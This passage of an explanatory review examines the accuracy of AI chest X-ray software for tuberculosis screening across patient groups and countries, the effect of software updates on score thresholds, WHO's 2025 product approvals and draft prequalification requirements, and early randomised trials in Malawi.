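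Some of these false alarms may be early signs of disease. In *PET–CT benchmarked detection and 5-year progression of asymptomatic tuberculosis* (2026), researchers took chest X-rays of 250 people and scanned them with PET–CT, which combines a detailed three-dimensional X-ray with a tracer that collects in inflamed tissue. CAD4TB, qXR and Lunit's product all gave higher scores to people whose scans suggested inactive tuberculosis than to people with normal lungs or other lesions. Over the next five years, doctors diagnosed tuberculosis in 18 people without symptoms, 14 of whom had initial scans suggesting active or inactive disease. Eighteen cases are few, but they suggest that programmes should keep track of people with a high score and a negative sputum test.

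### Tuberculosis that leaves little to see

Much of what an X-ray shows is the body's reaction to the bacteria, such as the cavities that form when inflammation destroys lung tissue. HIV weakens that reaction by killing CD4 cells, a type of white blood cell, so people with advanced HIV often have no cavities. Their X-rays may look normal or show vague shadows that could be pneumonia. Early disease may have caused little damage yet. People whose sputum contains too few bacteria to show under a microscope ("smear-negative" patients) also tend to have fainter signs.

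Tavaziva, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Chest X-ray Analysis With Deep Learning-Based Software as a Triage Test*, measured both effects in work that began as one of the WHO panel's three triage evaluations. They combined the individual records of 3,727 people from four studies who had gone to a clinic with symptoms. Tests confirmed tuberculosis in 645 people, and 621 people had HIV. The team ran three products on the same X-rays, using one threshold per product that caught 90% of all cases. The table gives the difference in sensitivity in percentage points, adjusted for other characteristics, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

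| | People with HIV compared with people without | Smear-negative compared with smear-positive |
|---|---|---|
| CAD4TB | −13.4 (−21.1 to −6.9) | −12.3 (−19.5 to −6.1) |
| qXR | −13.4 (−21.5 to −6.6) | −16.6 (−24.4 to −9.9) |
| Lunit INSIGHT CXR | +2.2 (−3.6 to +6.3) | −17.2 (−24.6 to −10.5) |

All three products lost sensitivity when there were few bacteria, but Lunit's product did not lose any in people with HIV. Because the products read the same images, at least part of the HIV gap must come from the software, not the patients. Lunit's product may have learned to recognise the less typical signs of tuberculosis in people with HIV. It may also have scored everyone with HIV higher, which would protect sensitivity but cause more false alarms.

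Tavaziva and colleagues conclude that users need thresholds derived from their own patients, separated by HIV status and by smear status. A clinic can use separate thresholds by HIV status because it can offer an HIV test before the X-ray, but it can't do this for smear status, because a smear requires sputum and the software's result is supposed to determine whether to collect any.

Outside clinics, the evidence on whether HIV affects accuracy is mixed. Fehr and colleagues found no difference in CAD4TB's accuracy by HIV status, although 41 of their 99 confirmed cases had the virus. They suggest that treatment explains this, because 34 of the 41 were taking antiretroviral drugs, which let the immune system recover. But Scott, Perumal and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis*, found an AUC of 0.76 in people with HIV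 and 0.85 in people without it. They used a newer version of CAD4TB and had 141 cases with HIV. Fehr and colleagues may have had too few cases to detect a gap of that size.

The software did worst among people with severely weakened immune systems. Ruano Camps, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening*, studied a clinic in Maputo, Mozambique, that takes patients with advanced HIV. Of 487 new patients in a year, 238 had an X-ray that qXR scored, and doctors diagnosed tuberculosis in 116 of them. At the national threshold of 0.5, the manufacturer's default, qXR flagged 58 of the 116, a sensitivity of 50%, and cleared 112 of the 122 others.

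A lower threshold would have helped only a little. The software classified 43 of the 116 patients' X-rays as normal, and the average score in its "normal" category was 0.07. If the clinic had tested everyone whose X-ray the software classified as abnormal in any way, that would have included 73 of the 116 patients, or 63%.

The 50% figure is uncertain because the laboratory confirmed only 24 of the 116 diagnoses. Doctors made the rest from symptoms, other tests and the X-ray itself. If some of these patients did not have tuberculosis, the software looks worse than it is. But doctors who can see the X-ray are more likely to diagnose people with visible signs, which makes the software look better. The software flagged 13 of the 24 confirmed cases (54%), so the result does not depend entirely on the doctors' judgement.

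X-rays detect fewer tuberculosis cases as the immune system weakens, so WHO offers people with HIV ways to be tested without one. Under its 2021 screening guideline, programmes can screen them with a molecular sputum test or a blood test for inflammation. The guideline also recommends molecular testing for all adult and adolescent inpatients with HIV on medical wards where more than 10% of patients have tuberculosis. WHO separately recommends a urine test for lipoarabinomannan, a component of the bacterium's cell wall, for some people with HIV, particularly those who are seriously ill or have very low CD4 counts. The urine test detects more cases as the immune system weakens, and it works for people who cannot cough up sputum.

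Normal X-rays are common enough among people with HIV and tuberculosis that it is dangerous to use X-rays alone to decide who gets tested. Wang and colleagues describe a study in Cape Town of adults who had both diseases but no symptoms, in which 10 of the 14 who had an X-ray had normal findings. If a programme tested only people with abnormal X-rays, it would have missed most of those patients, whether a person or software read the images. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that a low AI score should never prevent or delay a test that a person with HIV would otherwise get.

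### The same product in Lima and Maputo

At a hospital in Lima, Peru, the same version of qXR at the same threshold of 0.5 gave almost the opposite result from Maputo. For *Accuracy of digital chest x-ray analysis with artificial intelligence software* (2024), Biewer, Tzelios and colleagues enrolled patients on the day of admission and took at least two sputum samples from each. One group had a cough or a risk factor such as past tuberculosis, and the other had neither. The Lima figures below use culture as the reference standard.

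| | Lima, cough or risk factor | Lima, neither | Maputo, advanced HIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 387 | 172 | 238 |
| With tuberculosis | 65 | 0 | 116 |
| Sensitivity | 91% | no cases | 50% |
| Specificity | 32% | 94% | 92% |

In the first Lima group, the software would have sent 278 of the 387 patients for a test. Many of them had other lung problems. qXR marked a shadow on 81% of the X-rays, signs of lung tissue filled with fluid or other material on 62%, and scarring on 47%. Biewer and colleagues point to pneumonia and other acute illness, and to chronic lung disease in a city with heavy air pollution. Past tuberculosis explains only part of the problem, because specificity rose only to 40% when the researchers excluded everyone who had had it.

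Raising the threshold to 0.7 increased specificity to 44% without missing any more cases, so the default was a poor choice for this hospital. But 44% was still far below WHO's 70% target. With an AUC of 0.78, the software could not separate this hospital's patients with tuberculosis from those without it well enough to meet WHO's targets for both sensitivity and specificity. Earlier versions of qXR had met both targets among outpatients in Bangladesh and Pakistan.

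The overall figures from the Lima hospital are not enough for a programme to predict how many inpatients the software would refer, because that depends on how many of them cough. The programme could not rely heavily on the 94% either, because the group without a cough or risk factor included only one person with any positive test for tuberculosis, too few to estimate sensitivity.

Silica dust scars the lungs (silicosis) and makes tuberculosis more likely, so many of South Africa's former gold miners have both diseases. *Accuracy of Computer-Aided Detection of Occupational Lung Disease* (Ehrlich et al., 2022) compared two commercial products' readings of 501 ex-miners' X-rays with those of doctors who specialise in miners' lungs. At thresholds that gave at least 90% sensitivity, one product had a specificity above 70% in most comparisons and the other fell short. However, the doctors' readings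 counted old and active tuberculosis together, and the researchers had no sputum results. High agreement with the doctors therefore does not show that the software can identify the miners who need treatment.

*The Case for Local AI Development* (2026) reports that current products distinguished miners' diseased lungs from normal ones with AUCs above 0.90. When they had to find tuberculosis alone among X-rays showing tuberculosis, silicosis or both, the best product's AUC fell to 0.81.

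### From the clinic to the village

Fehr and colleagues found that a threshold suited to clinic patients worked poorly in their survey. In the pilot phase, they used a CAD4TB threshold of 60, which earlier studies of patients had found to be more than 80% sensitive. Among 1,090 people, the software flagged only 54 of the 198 X-rays (27%) that the survey's radiologist called abnormal. They later settled on a very low threshold of 25. In the main analysis, a third of the 99 people with confirmed tuberculosis scored below 60.

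Almost 80% of those 99 people had no symptoms, so many were probably at an earlier stage of disease than the patients in clinic studies. Fehr and colleagues note that the X-ray collections available for training software come from patients diagnosed in clinics. The developer of CAD4TB has not published what its training data contained, so outsiders cannot tell whether it included X-rays of people like these.

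Scott and colleagues pooled data from five South African studies of community screening, covering 501 people with tuberculosis and 938 without. In this analysis, CAD4TB had a specificity of 44.9% at 90% sensitivity. The AUC was lower in people without symptoms than in people with them (0.79 vs 0.85), in people over 55 than in younger people (0.76 vs 0.85), and in people with past tuberculosis than in others (0.77 vs 0.84). At the manufacturer's threshold of 50, the software would have missed 190 of the 501 cases.

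The missed cases may be less dangerous to other people than their number suggests. Scott and colleagues looked for three signs that patients were infectious: bacteria visible under a microscope, live bacteria in the air they coughed out, and a cavity on the X-ray. Of 131 patients with all three results, 44 had at least one sign. The software caught all 44 at a threshold of 5 and 41 at a threshold of 10. Cavities are easy to see on an X-ray, so including them in the definition favours the software. Any patients the software misses still go home with untreated disease.

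Estimated specificity was higher in Kenya's national survey than in South Africa. Mungai, Ong'ang'o and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of computer-aided chest X-ray in community-based tuberculosis screening*, estimated that an older version of CAD4TB had 83.3% specificity at 95% sensitivity. Most of the difference probably comes from verification bias, which lowers measured specificity. The South African study measured specificity only in people who had a sputum result and had symptoms, risk factors or an abnormal X-ray. Mungai and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate accuracy among all 61,848 Kenyans with a usable X-ray, only 8,966 of whom had given sputum. If the model is right about those who gave none, the Kenyan figure is closer to what a programme screening everybody would see.

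The people included in a study can distort human readers' results just as much. *Diagnostic accuracy of three computer-aided detection systems for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis* (Gelaw, Kik and colleagues, 2023) reports the migrant evaluation that the WHO panel had seen. It covered 1,769 migrants bound for the United States who had sputum results, only 27 of whom reported a symptom. Screening centres took sputum mainly when an X-ray or a doctor's examination raised suspicion, so 91% of the participants without tuberculosis had abnormal X-rays. Two expert radiologists who reread the images caught 98.3% of the cases and cleared 13.7% of those without the disease.

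Those two figures match the highest human sensitivity (98%) and the lowest human specificity (14%) in the panel's screening ranges. Both extremes therefore almost certainly came from this unusual group, and they are a poor guide to how radiologists perform on ordinary people. The match also supports the 98% given in WHO's annex rather than the 93% in its guideline.

Gelaw and colleagues also found that the products' ranking depended on the reference standard. Against sputum results, Lunit's product had an AUC of 0.85, qXR 0.75 and CAD4TB 0.71. Against the radiologists' readings, qXR had an AUC of 0.81 and both Lunit's product and CAD4TB had 0.87, so CAD4TB was much better at predicting how a radiologist would read an X-ray than at predicting who had tuberculosis.

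### Five countries and seven

Two multi-country studies from 2026, both of people with symptoms, can seem to conflict. Crowder and colleagues enrolled patients in five countries under the same entry rules and tested them in the same way. Chen and colleagues reported that CAD4TB reached 90% sensitivity and 70.3% specificity, which narrowly met WHO's target for triage.

The researchers chose the threshold using these same patients, which fixed the sensitivity. As in the WHO panel's evaluations, only the specificity is a finding. A pooled figure can also hide large differences between countries. Five countries of equal size with sensitivities of 80%, 85%, 92%, 95% and 98% would average 90%, but screening in the first would miss one case in five.

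Worodria and colleagues compared five products among adults in seven countries who had coughed for at least two weeks. Chen and colleagues report that accuracy varied substantially by country at a common threshold. The software caught a smaller share of cases among women and people with HIV, and cleared a smaller share of people without the disease among men, older people and people with past tuberculosis.

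The five-country study shows that one product can rank clinic patients well enough, across several countries, to meet the targets on average, but it does not test whether the chosen threshold works in a sixth country. The seven-country study is the better guide to that question, and it indicates that a threshold chosen elsewhere is likely to perform differently locally. Tavaziva and colleagues also found, in their pooled data, that each product's sensitivity and specificity changed from study to study even though the threshold stayed fixed.

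Some of the variation in accuracy between countries must come from their different shares of people with HIV or past tuberculosis. Countries also buy different X-ray machines, and Codlin and colleagues found that the machine affected the results of some products. A programme therefore may not be able to estimate its accuracy from a description of its patients alone, without new sputum tests.

The gap between men and women is harder to explain. Chen and colleagues cite a study, with culture as the reference standard, in which CAD4TB caught 98% of men with tuberculosis and 88% of women. They also note that the size and direction of the gap vary between products and places. Women may come to clinics at an earlier stage of disease, or their X-rays may look different for reasons unrelated to tuberculosis. One response is to set a separate threshold for women, though in Uganda separate thresholds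 by age and sex found only about two more cases in every hundred.

### Whether human readers fail on the same people

Weak results in these groups are a reason to reject the software only if a human reader would do better. In Lusaka, HIV reduced the radiologists' sensitivity more than the software's. In Tavaziva and colleagues' pooled data, the three products were about as accurate as human readers. In the South African community studies, the expert reader caught 85.6% of cases and correctly cleared 49.8% of people without tuberculosis when any abnormality counted as a positive result. At almost the same sensitivity, CAD4TB cleared 54.1%, so these people were hard for both to classify.

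Fehr and colleagues' survey gives the most detail on why accuracy changed. Their radiologist, who had more than 35 years of local experience, missed 19 of the 99 confirmed cases. At thresholds with about the same sensitivity, a newer version of CAD4TB would have missed 17 to 23 and cleared a similar share of healthy people.

The radiologist also judged 202 X-rays to be diagnostic of active tuberculosis, but the laboratory confirmed the disease in only 30 of those people. Of the other 172, 110 (64%) had had tuberculosis before. The newer CAD4TB gave the 172 a median score of 78, compared with 61 for the confirmed cases. Some of the 172 may have had active disease that a single sputum sample missed, but many probably had scars that misled both the radiologist and the software.

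Researchers have rarely measured directly whether past tuberculosis makes human readers less accurate. In *Clinical and radiographic characteristics of presumptive tuberculosis patients previously treated for tuberculosis*, two radiologists read the X-rays of previously treated patients in Zambia, but the team had too little data on other patients to make the comparison. So nobody yet knows whether a human reader, perhaps one who can ask about the patient's history, would raise fewer false alarms in this group than software does.

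Miners' X-rays are also hard for human readers to interpret. In *Trends in silicosis prevalence and the healthy worker effect among gold miners*, two readers looked for silicosis in the same 841 images and agreed on 67% of them (kappa 0.36). The first reader agreed with 65% of the second reader's negative silicosis findings in images where the first reader saw no signs of tuberculosis, but with only 21% in images where the first reader saw such signs.

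Some cases do not show on an X-ray, so no reader can detect them from the image. Wang and colleagues describe Canadian patients who had no symptoms but whose cultures grew the bacterium. Of 14 patients whose X-rays showed no abnormality in the lung tissue, a CT scan found minimal disease in seven and a cavity with moderately advanced disease in one. Better training data might help software detect faint or unusual signs, but not disease that is missing from the image.

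Human readers also miss cases that are visible on X-rays. In another Canadian comparison that Wang and colleagues cite, the original readers missed 68% to 82% of the cavities that experts later identified. *Deep learning, computer-aided radiography reading for tuberculosis* (Nash, Kadavigere and colleagues, 2020) found that radiologists at a hospital in India caught 56% of confirmed cases, while an older version of qXR caught 71%. Part of that gap may reflect how cautious the radiologists were and where the researchers set qXR's threshold.

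The largest gap between software and radiologists in any of these groups was among people aged 65 and over in Jiangshan, a county in eastern China, and caution explains much of it. A programme there X-rayed this age group each year from 2020 to 2022. *The performance of computer-aided detection for chest radiography in tuberculosis screening* compares the radiologists' original readings with those of a newer version of JF CXR-1, later run on the same 129,776 X-rays.

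| | Radiologists | Software |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays flagged | 1,579 (1.2%) | 16,129 (12.4%) |
| Confirmed cases flagged, out of 101 | 46 | 84 |
| X-rays flagged per case | 34 | 192 |

The software caught 38 more cases than the radiologists, but it flagged about 383 extra X-rays for each additional case. The radiologists may have read the images well and reserved the word "suspected" for the most obvious disease, because old people's lungs have many harmless marks. The 101 cases include only those that the health service eventually confirmed and reported, so both the radiologists and the software may have missed others.

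## Product-by-product approval and software updates, 2022 to 2026

Every accuracy figure for CAD applies only to one version of one product, and companies release new versions about once a year. The WHO panel judged version 6 of CAD4TB and version 2 of qXR, and the makers soon replaced both but kept the product names. In *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions*, Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) contrast this with laboratory tests, which rarely change and usually get a new name when they do, as Xpert did with Xpert Ultra.

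WHO required other products to do no worse than the three reviewed ones, but left it unclear whether a new version of a reviewed product needed the same outside testing. A programme could therefore run software that no outsider had tested, at a threshold chosen for an earlier version.

### Better software, different scores

Qin, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products*, ran old and new versions of CAD4TB and qXR on 12,890 X-rays from the three Dhaka centres where Qin had earlier compared five products with radiologists. Everyone had symptoms and gave sputum, and 4,308 people tested positive on Xpert. The researchers ran the software themselves, and the companies never had access to the images.

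| | AUC | Threshold for 90% sensitivity | Specificity there |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD4TB version 6 | 0.823 | 62 | 61.4% |
| CAD4TB version 7 | 0.903 | 50 | 72.8% |
| qXR version 2 | 0.872 | 61 | 66.8% |
| qXR version 3 | 0.906 | 60 | 74.2% |

Both updates improved the software. The Dhaka radiologists caught 88.2% of the cases and cleared 62.8% of the people without tuberculosis. At the same sensitivity, CAD4TB version 6, which the panel reviewed, cleared 64.1%, making it about as good as these radiologists at triage. Version 7, which programmes could buy a little later, did much better and cleared 76.0%.

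But version 7 of CAD4TB also scored people differently from version 6. The median score of people with tuberculosis rose from 81 to 97, and the median for everyone else fell from 53 to 10. At a threshold of 60, a programme using version 6 would have caught 92% of cases and saved about 43% of its Xpert tests. If it had switched to version 7 and kept that threshold, it would have caught 88% and saved about 55%. Among 1,000 people with the study's mix of patients, that is about 120 fewer tests and 13 more missed cases.

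A manager would be unlikely to notice the problem. The laboratory would have less work and a larger share of positive tests, which would look like progress, and the extra missed cases would not be recorded.

The qXR update would not have caused this harm. At a threshold of 50, the two versions caught almost the same share of cases (93.0% and 92.5%), and in the researchers' model the new one saved 57.8% of tests instead of 50.9%. Users cannot tell from a version number whether an update is like this one or like CAD4TB's. Qin and colleagues therefore argue that evaluators should treat each new version as a new product, and they call for an independent centre that could test new versions quickly. They also note that companies update users' software automatically, so a programme may not choose when its threshold becomes outdated.

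### The Lunit update

Codlin, Vo and colleagues found the opposite kind of error when they compared versions 3.1 and 3.9 of Lunit INSIGHT CXR. The X-rays came from 2,708 people screened at community events in Ho Chi Minh City between 2019 and 2021, of whom 280 had a positive Xpert Ultra test. Version 3.9 gave nearly everyone a higher score, and the median rose from 0.35 to 0.61 overall and from 0.29 to 0.57 among people without tuberculosis.

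| Version and threshold | Cases flagged, out of 280 | Others flagged, out of 2,428 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 at 0.217 | 253 | 1,315 | 90.4% | 45.8% |
| 3.9 at 0.217 | 270 | 1,868 | 96.4% | 23.1% |
| 3.9 at 0.480 | 253 | 1,380 | 90.4% | 43.2% |

Keeping the old threshold would have required 570 more sputum tests, an increase of 36.4%, and found 17 more cases. Some programmes would gladly pay for one extra case per 34 tests, since the Ugandan researchers accepted up to 50 tests per extra case. But the money would have been spent without anyone deciding to spend it, and a laboratory already at its limit, like the one serving the MSF truck in Manila, could not have done the extra tests.

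With the threshold reset to 0.480, the new version caught exactly as many cases as the old one and needed 65 more tests, a difference that could be due to chance. Its AUC was 0.78, up from 0.76, but most of the gain came at thresholds that catch between 25% and 75% of cases, which is too few for screening. The AUC rose most in people who had had tuberculosis before, from 0.67 to 0.73, but most of that gain came in the same range. A programme that upgraded to reduce false alarms in these people might see little benefit.

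For a programme using Lunit's default threshold of 0.50, the update would have reduced the share of people with tuberculosis who scored below the threshold from 26.4% under version 3.1 to 10.4% under version 3.9. The same update could therefore more than halve the cases missed by a programme that had not calibrated its threshold, while overloading the laboratory of one that had calibrated carefully.

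The 36.4% figure does not apply to ordinary screening. Only 3,231 of the 30,135 people screened had a sputum test, and a radiologist at the events had selected most of them, so the sample contains few normal lungs. Lunit also ran the software itself, though without knowing the test results. Neither point casts much doubt on the shift in scores, which is large and appears in people with and without tuberculosis.

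Codlin and colleagues complain that developers have told programmes little about what changes between versions. Some updates only speed up the software or change its interface, and a programme could adopt those immediately. Users have discovered changes to the algorithm itself only by looking for them.

Programmes cannot keep up if every such change requires a new calibration study, because the company would probably release another version before a study in a low-prevalence population ended. A cheaper method is to keep the X-rays and sputum results from the first calibration and run the new version on the same X-rays. In the Vietnamese data, even the crude rule of setting the new threshold so that the software flags as many people as before would have worked. Programmes would need access to the new version before it goes live, or a way of going back to the old one, and they seldom run two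 versions side by side.

### Six products pass in 2025

In their South African study, published in 2024, Qin and colleagues counted 16 CAD products on the market. Each country had to judge them from whatever studies it could find.

In 2024 WHO invited manufacturers to submit their software for a common test. FIND, which had supplied three of the 2020 panel's six evaluations, ran the products on its validation platform. WHO's technical advisory group on tuberculosis diagnostics considered the results in Geneva in January 2025. In June WHO announced that six products had met its standard for screening people aged 15 and over, according to the text reproduced by EATG, a European organisation of people affected by HIV, in *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025).

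The platform holds X-rays with the patients' names removed, linked to clinical details, laboratory results and expert readings. Most of the X-rays come from low- and middle-income countries, according to Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*. An earlier FIND study, *Detection of other pathologies when utilising computer-assisted digital solutions for TB screening*, kept developers away from the images. Each company installed its software on a virtual machine that FIND controlled, then FIND removed the company's access and processed the X-rays itself. This avoids a weakness of the 2021 study of 12 products, in which nine companies received the images and sent back scores.

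WHO announced the number of successful products but not their names, their versions or how many entrants had failed. One of the six is Genki, the Indian product that beat ordinary clinicians in the later Vietnamese screening study. Codlin and colleagues mention the endorsement in their report of that study.

The FIND report is an annex to WHO's *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025), which reports results for community screening separately from those for health facilities. Buyers need these separate results more than the list of six, because a product can do well among coughing patients at a clinic and much worse among people who feel healthy. FIND did the testing and the advisory group made the decision, but the group's members included Heidi Albert of FIND's South African office.

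This was a large improvement on 2021, when the panel judged CAD as a class. The advisory group judged individual products that FIND had tested for the purpose. But such a test covers only the version the company submitted. Nguyen and colleagues, one of whom works at WHO, say that programmes still need short local studies to check the threshold, strict records of which version they are using, and a new check after every substantive update.

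WHO repeated the recommendation in a 2025 guideline on tuberculosis and other illnesses, where it was still conditional and still said that programmes "may" use the software in place of human readers.

### What WHO means by replacing a reader

WHO has a stricter procedure for individual medical products, called prequalification. Its assessors examine a manufacturer's evidence and quality controls and inspect the company. Products that pass go on a list that countries and aid agencies use when buying, but they can later lose their place. In February 2024 WHO drafted the requirements for CAD in *Screening and Triage of TB Using Computer Aided Detection Software* (2024).

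The draft covers only software meant to replace a human reader, and excludes software that assists one. WHO defines such software as replacing only the decision that a trained radiologist would make. A trained radiographer still takes the X-ray, checks the image quality and looks for implants or foreign objects that could cause the software to misread the image. The software should also warn the user of poor images. A programme that cut back on radiographers as well as radiologists would therefore be using the software in a way that WHO does not intend.

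A manufacturer has to compare its software with human readers on the same X-rays, and measure both against laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis. Showing that software and readers agree is not enough. The evidence must come from at least two of WHO's world regions, include results at the company's recommended threshold, and cover groups such as people with HIV or past tuberculosis. At least one study should take place in the field, with the kind of staff who would use the product.

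The software is compared with a panel of at least three radiologists. Yet in an annex on study size, WHO says that the readers should be typical of those who would interpret X-rays in practice, and in many of the places that need CAD those are not radiologists. The choice of readers could decide whether a product passes. In the Vietnamese comparison of 12 products, Lunit's beat the less experienced reader but not the expert. Radiologists are the more cautious choice, because software that matches them will probably do at least as well as a clinical officer, but many clinics do not meet that standard today.

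The draft goes further on software updates than the 2021 recommendation did. The company must submit certificates for the version it wants WHO to list, provide a log of earlier versions, and explain why any study of an older version still applies. WHO also points manufacturers to American draft guidance on change-control plans, in which a company states in advance how it will change its software and test the result. Such a plan could let a company make small updates without repeating the whole process, but an update like CAD4TB's, which changed the whole scoring scale, would presumably need new evidence.

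### Why the studies have to be so large

WHO recommends at least 760 people with confirmed tuberculosis and more than 1,500 without it for a study that selects the two groups separately. A study that enrols people as they come would need more than 3,100 people for triage, assuming 10% have the disease, or more than 15,350 for screening, assuming 2% do.

These numbers follow from the non-inferiority test that the software has to pass. WHO took a margin of 10 percentage points for its main figures, and 20 as a looser alternative. If *m* is the margin, *d* the amount by which the software really is worse, and *D* the share of patients on whom software and reader disagree, then

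cases needed ≈ *k* × *D* / (*m* − *d*)²

where *k* is a constant that depends on how sure the researchers want to be. WHO asks for 90% power, meaning that a study of an acceptable product should have a 90% chance of showing that it is acceptable.

The denominator does most of the work. If the software is really one point less sensitive than the readers, the study has to distinguish one point from ten, a gap of nine. If the software is really five points less sensitive, the gap is only five, and the number of cases should rise by about (9/5)², or 3.2 times. WHO's figures, for readers who catch 90% of cases, rise by a little less:

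| Study | Software 1 point less sensitive | Software 5 points less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Cases needed, if selected separately | 257 | 758 |
| People needed, triage at 10% prevalence | 3,070 | 8,280 |
| People needed, screening at 2% prevalence | 15,350 | 41,900 |

WHO included the five-point column because it expects poor calibration to make thresholds drift in real use, so software set to match a human reader will stop matching one. It calls that column the more realistic. But its recommended minimums take the 760 cases from the five-point column and the 3,100 and 15,350 people from the one-point column. Under the five-point assumption, a screening study would need nearly 42,000 people.

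Low prevalence accounts for the rest. At 2%, 15,350 people include only about 307 with tuberculosis. The study requires 257, and the extra 50 allow for error in the prevalence estimate. All 15,350 people need a sputum test, which costs about $200,000 at $13 each. Two sites doing ten tests a day each would need more than three years, and the company would have updated its software several times before the study ended.

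The figures also apply to a single population. If people with HIV make up 10% of cases, a manufacturer would need about 7,600 cases in all to reach the 760 needed to show that its product is good enough for them. WHO asks only for careful thought about which groups need the full number. The case for requiring it for people with HIV is strong, given how much worse CAD4TB and qXR performed among them in Tavaziva and colleagues' pooled data.

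These studies are large, but their ten-point margin is generous. If radiologists catch 90 of every 100 cases, software that caught 80 would miss twice as many. A product must do somewhat better than that to pass, because the study has to rule out a ten-point loss. With 760 cases, a product could pass with a measured sensitivity about seven points below the radiologists', if software and readers make their mistakes independently. Google's team used a five-point margin in Lusaka.

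### Measured against the evidence of 2021

The panel's evidence was not small by comparison, with 1,325 confirmed cases in screening alone. The differences are in study design. The draft requires results at the threshold that the manufacturer recommends, not one fitted afterwards to the same patients. It also requires the whole study to be designed around a margin for comparison with human readers, which the 2020 evaluators did not set.

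The draft also supplies the margin and study sizes that the 2021 condition for new products left out. WHO quotes the condition and interprets it as a margin of 10 to 20 points, but calculates the study sizes for a comparison with human readers instead of the three reviewed products. Human readers are the better comparator because the reviewed products' specificity varied widely.

Few published studies would meet the standard on their own. The 2020 Dhaka comparison easily exceeds the minimum size for triage, but it comes from one country, and each X-ray had only one reader. Google's Lusaka study had only a quarter of the 760 cases required. The software would also have failed a ten-point margin on specificity at its high-sensitivity threshold, although it ranked patients about as well as the radiologists did. For screening, none of the studies described so far tested sputum from 15,350 people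 regardless of their X-ray results.

WHO suggests in its annex on study size that, for screening, it might be better to set the software to match the readers' specificity, because the cost of extra tests often stops countries from using CAD at all. That would be a fairer comparison than the one the panel had, and closer to the choice screening programmes face.

As of late 2026, WHO does not appear to have finalised the draft or prequalified any CAD product. Countries don't have to wait for prequalification, as Dharmapuri Vachaspathi explains in *An Activist's Guide to Diagnostic Tools for Tuberculosis* (2025). Where no prequalification procedure exists for a type of tuberculosis test, WHO's tuberculosis programme assesses new products itself, and its recommendations hold until a procedure is in place. The 2025 approval of the six products fits that pattern. It gives buyers an independent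 result now, but without the inspections, version log and threat of removal that would come with prequalification.

A library of stored X-rays like FIND's is probably the only practical way to test software that changes every year, since evaluators could run a new version on it within days. But its images may not be representative of a given country's patients, and if companies resubmit until they pass, some will pass by luck. The draft accepts stored images as a supplement to studies of new patients, which is a reasonable compromise for a new product but slow for later updates.

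### New targets for every kind of screening test

WHO also publishes target product profiles, which describe the tests it wants developers to make. Researchers have for years judged CAD against the 2014 profiles' target of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. WHO replaced its screening profiles in August 2025. WHO (2025) explained that portable X-ray machines and CAD had changed what was possible, but that tools that are both cheap and accurate were still lacking.

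WHO's *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025) describes three kinds of test. The first is sensitive and specific enough to be used alone to decide who needs a sputum test. The second is highly sensitive and works as one of two screening steps. The third has moderate sensitivity but high specificity and is meant for places that existing screening tools cannot reach.

WHO has no separate profile for CAD and says it will not write one, so the software has to meet the same targets as a blood test or any other method. Where it fits depends partly on the threshold. At the very low threshold it needed in South Africa's community studies, CAD4TB is a plausible first step before another screening test. At the high threshold that researchers tried in Uganda, qXR is closer to the accuracy of the last kind of test, although it still needs an X-ray machine. None of the South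 African or Ugandan results comes near the first kind, a single test that finds nearly everyone with tuberculosis in a community and sends few healthy people to the laboratory.

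## Trials and programmes: what happened to the people screened

WHO's approvals and targets concern accuracy, and under its draft requirements for prequalification, manufacturers do not have to show that patients benefit. A high AI score helps a person with tuberculosis only if it leads to treatment early enough to matter. Researchers can measure the benefit by the number of cases found, the time to treatment, deaths, or transmission. The number of cases found is the easiest to measure, but it exaggerates the benefit because some of those people would have gone to a clinic a few weeks later anyway.

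Nguyen and colleagues concluded in April 2026 that evidence linking AI to survival, lasting cure or quality of life "remains limited". There seems to be no such evidence for replacing a human reader with AI. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to a software or human reading and then followed them to treatment or beyond. Two randomised trials, both in Malawi, used software to read one group's X-rays, but they compared that group with ordinary care.

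### The two randomised trials

The first trial, PROSPECT, recruited 1,462 adults who came to a clinic in Blantyre with a cough of any length and randomly assigned them to three groups (MacPherson, Webb and colleagues, 2021, *Computer-aided X-ray screening for tuberculosis and HIV testing among adults with cough*). Clinic staff treated the first group as usual and could order tuberculosis or HIV tests if they saw a reason to. The team offered the second group an HIV test and help with starting HIV treatment. The third group got the same offer plus a chest X-ray read by CAD4TB, and anyone whose X-ray scored 45 or more had an Xpert test.

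| | Usual care | HIV testing | HIV testing, X-ray and software |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 473 | 492 | 497 |
| Started tuberculosis treatment within 56 days | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Started on the first day | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Untreated tuberculosis found at day 56 | 2 of 382 tested | 4 of 414 | 2 of 410 |
| Known deaths by day 56 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

People in the software group started treatment at 2.86 times the rate of those in usual care (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 7.87). But they also got the HIV test, so a fairer measure of what the X-ray and software added is the comparison with the second group, which got the test without them. That ratio was 1.89 (0.80 to 4.46), which is compatible with no effect. The trial was too small because the team had expected 17% of patients to start treatment, and only 1% to 3% did.

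The last two rows of the table don't fit well with the claim that the software found cases that usual care missed. If usual care had missed ten people whom the software would have caught, the sputum tests at day 56 should have found most of them. They found two in the usual-care group, the same number as in the software group. MacPherson and colleagues could not explain this and suggested it was due to chance. The software group may by chance have included more people with tuberculosis, which would explain part of the gain. The evidence for earlier treatment is a little better, but it also rests on a handful of patients.

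PROSPECT could not show whether software can replace a reader, because usual care did not include a routine X-ray for a person to read. A radiologist given the same X-rays and the same quick Xpert tests might have done as well. For safety, a consultant radiologist also read the software group's X-rays remotely, and staff phoned people back if something looked wrong.

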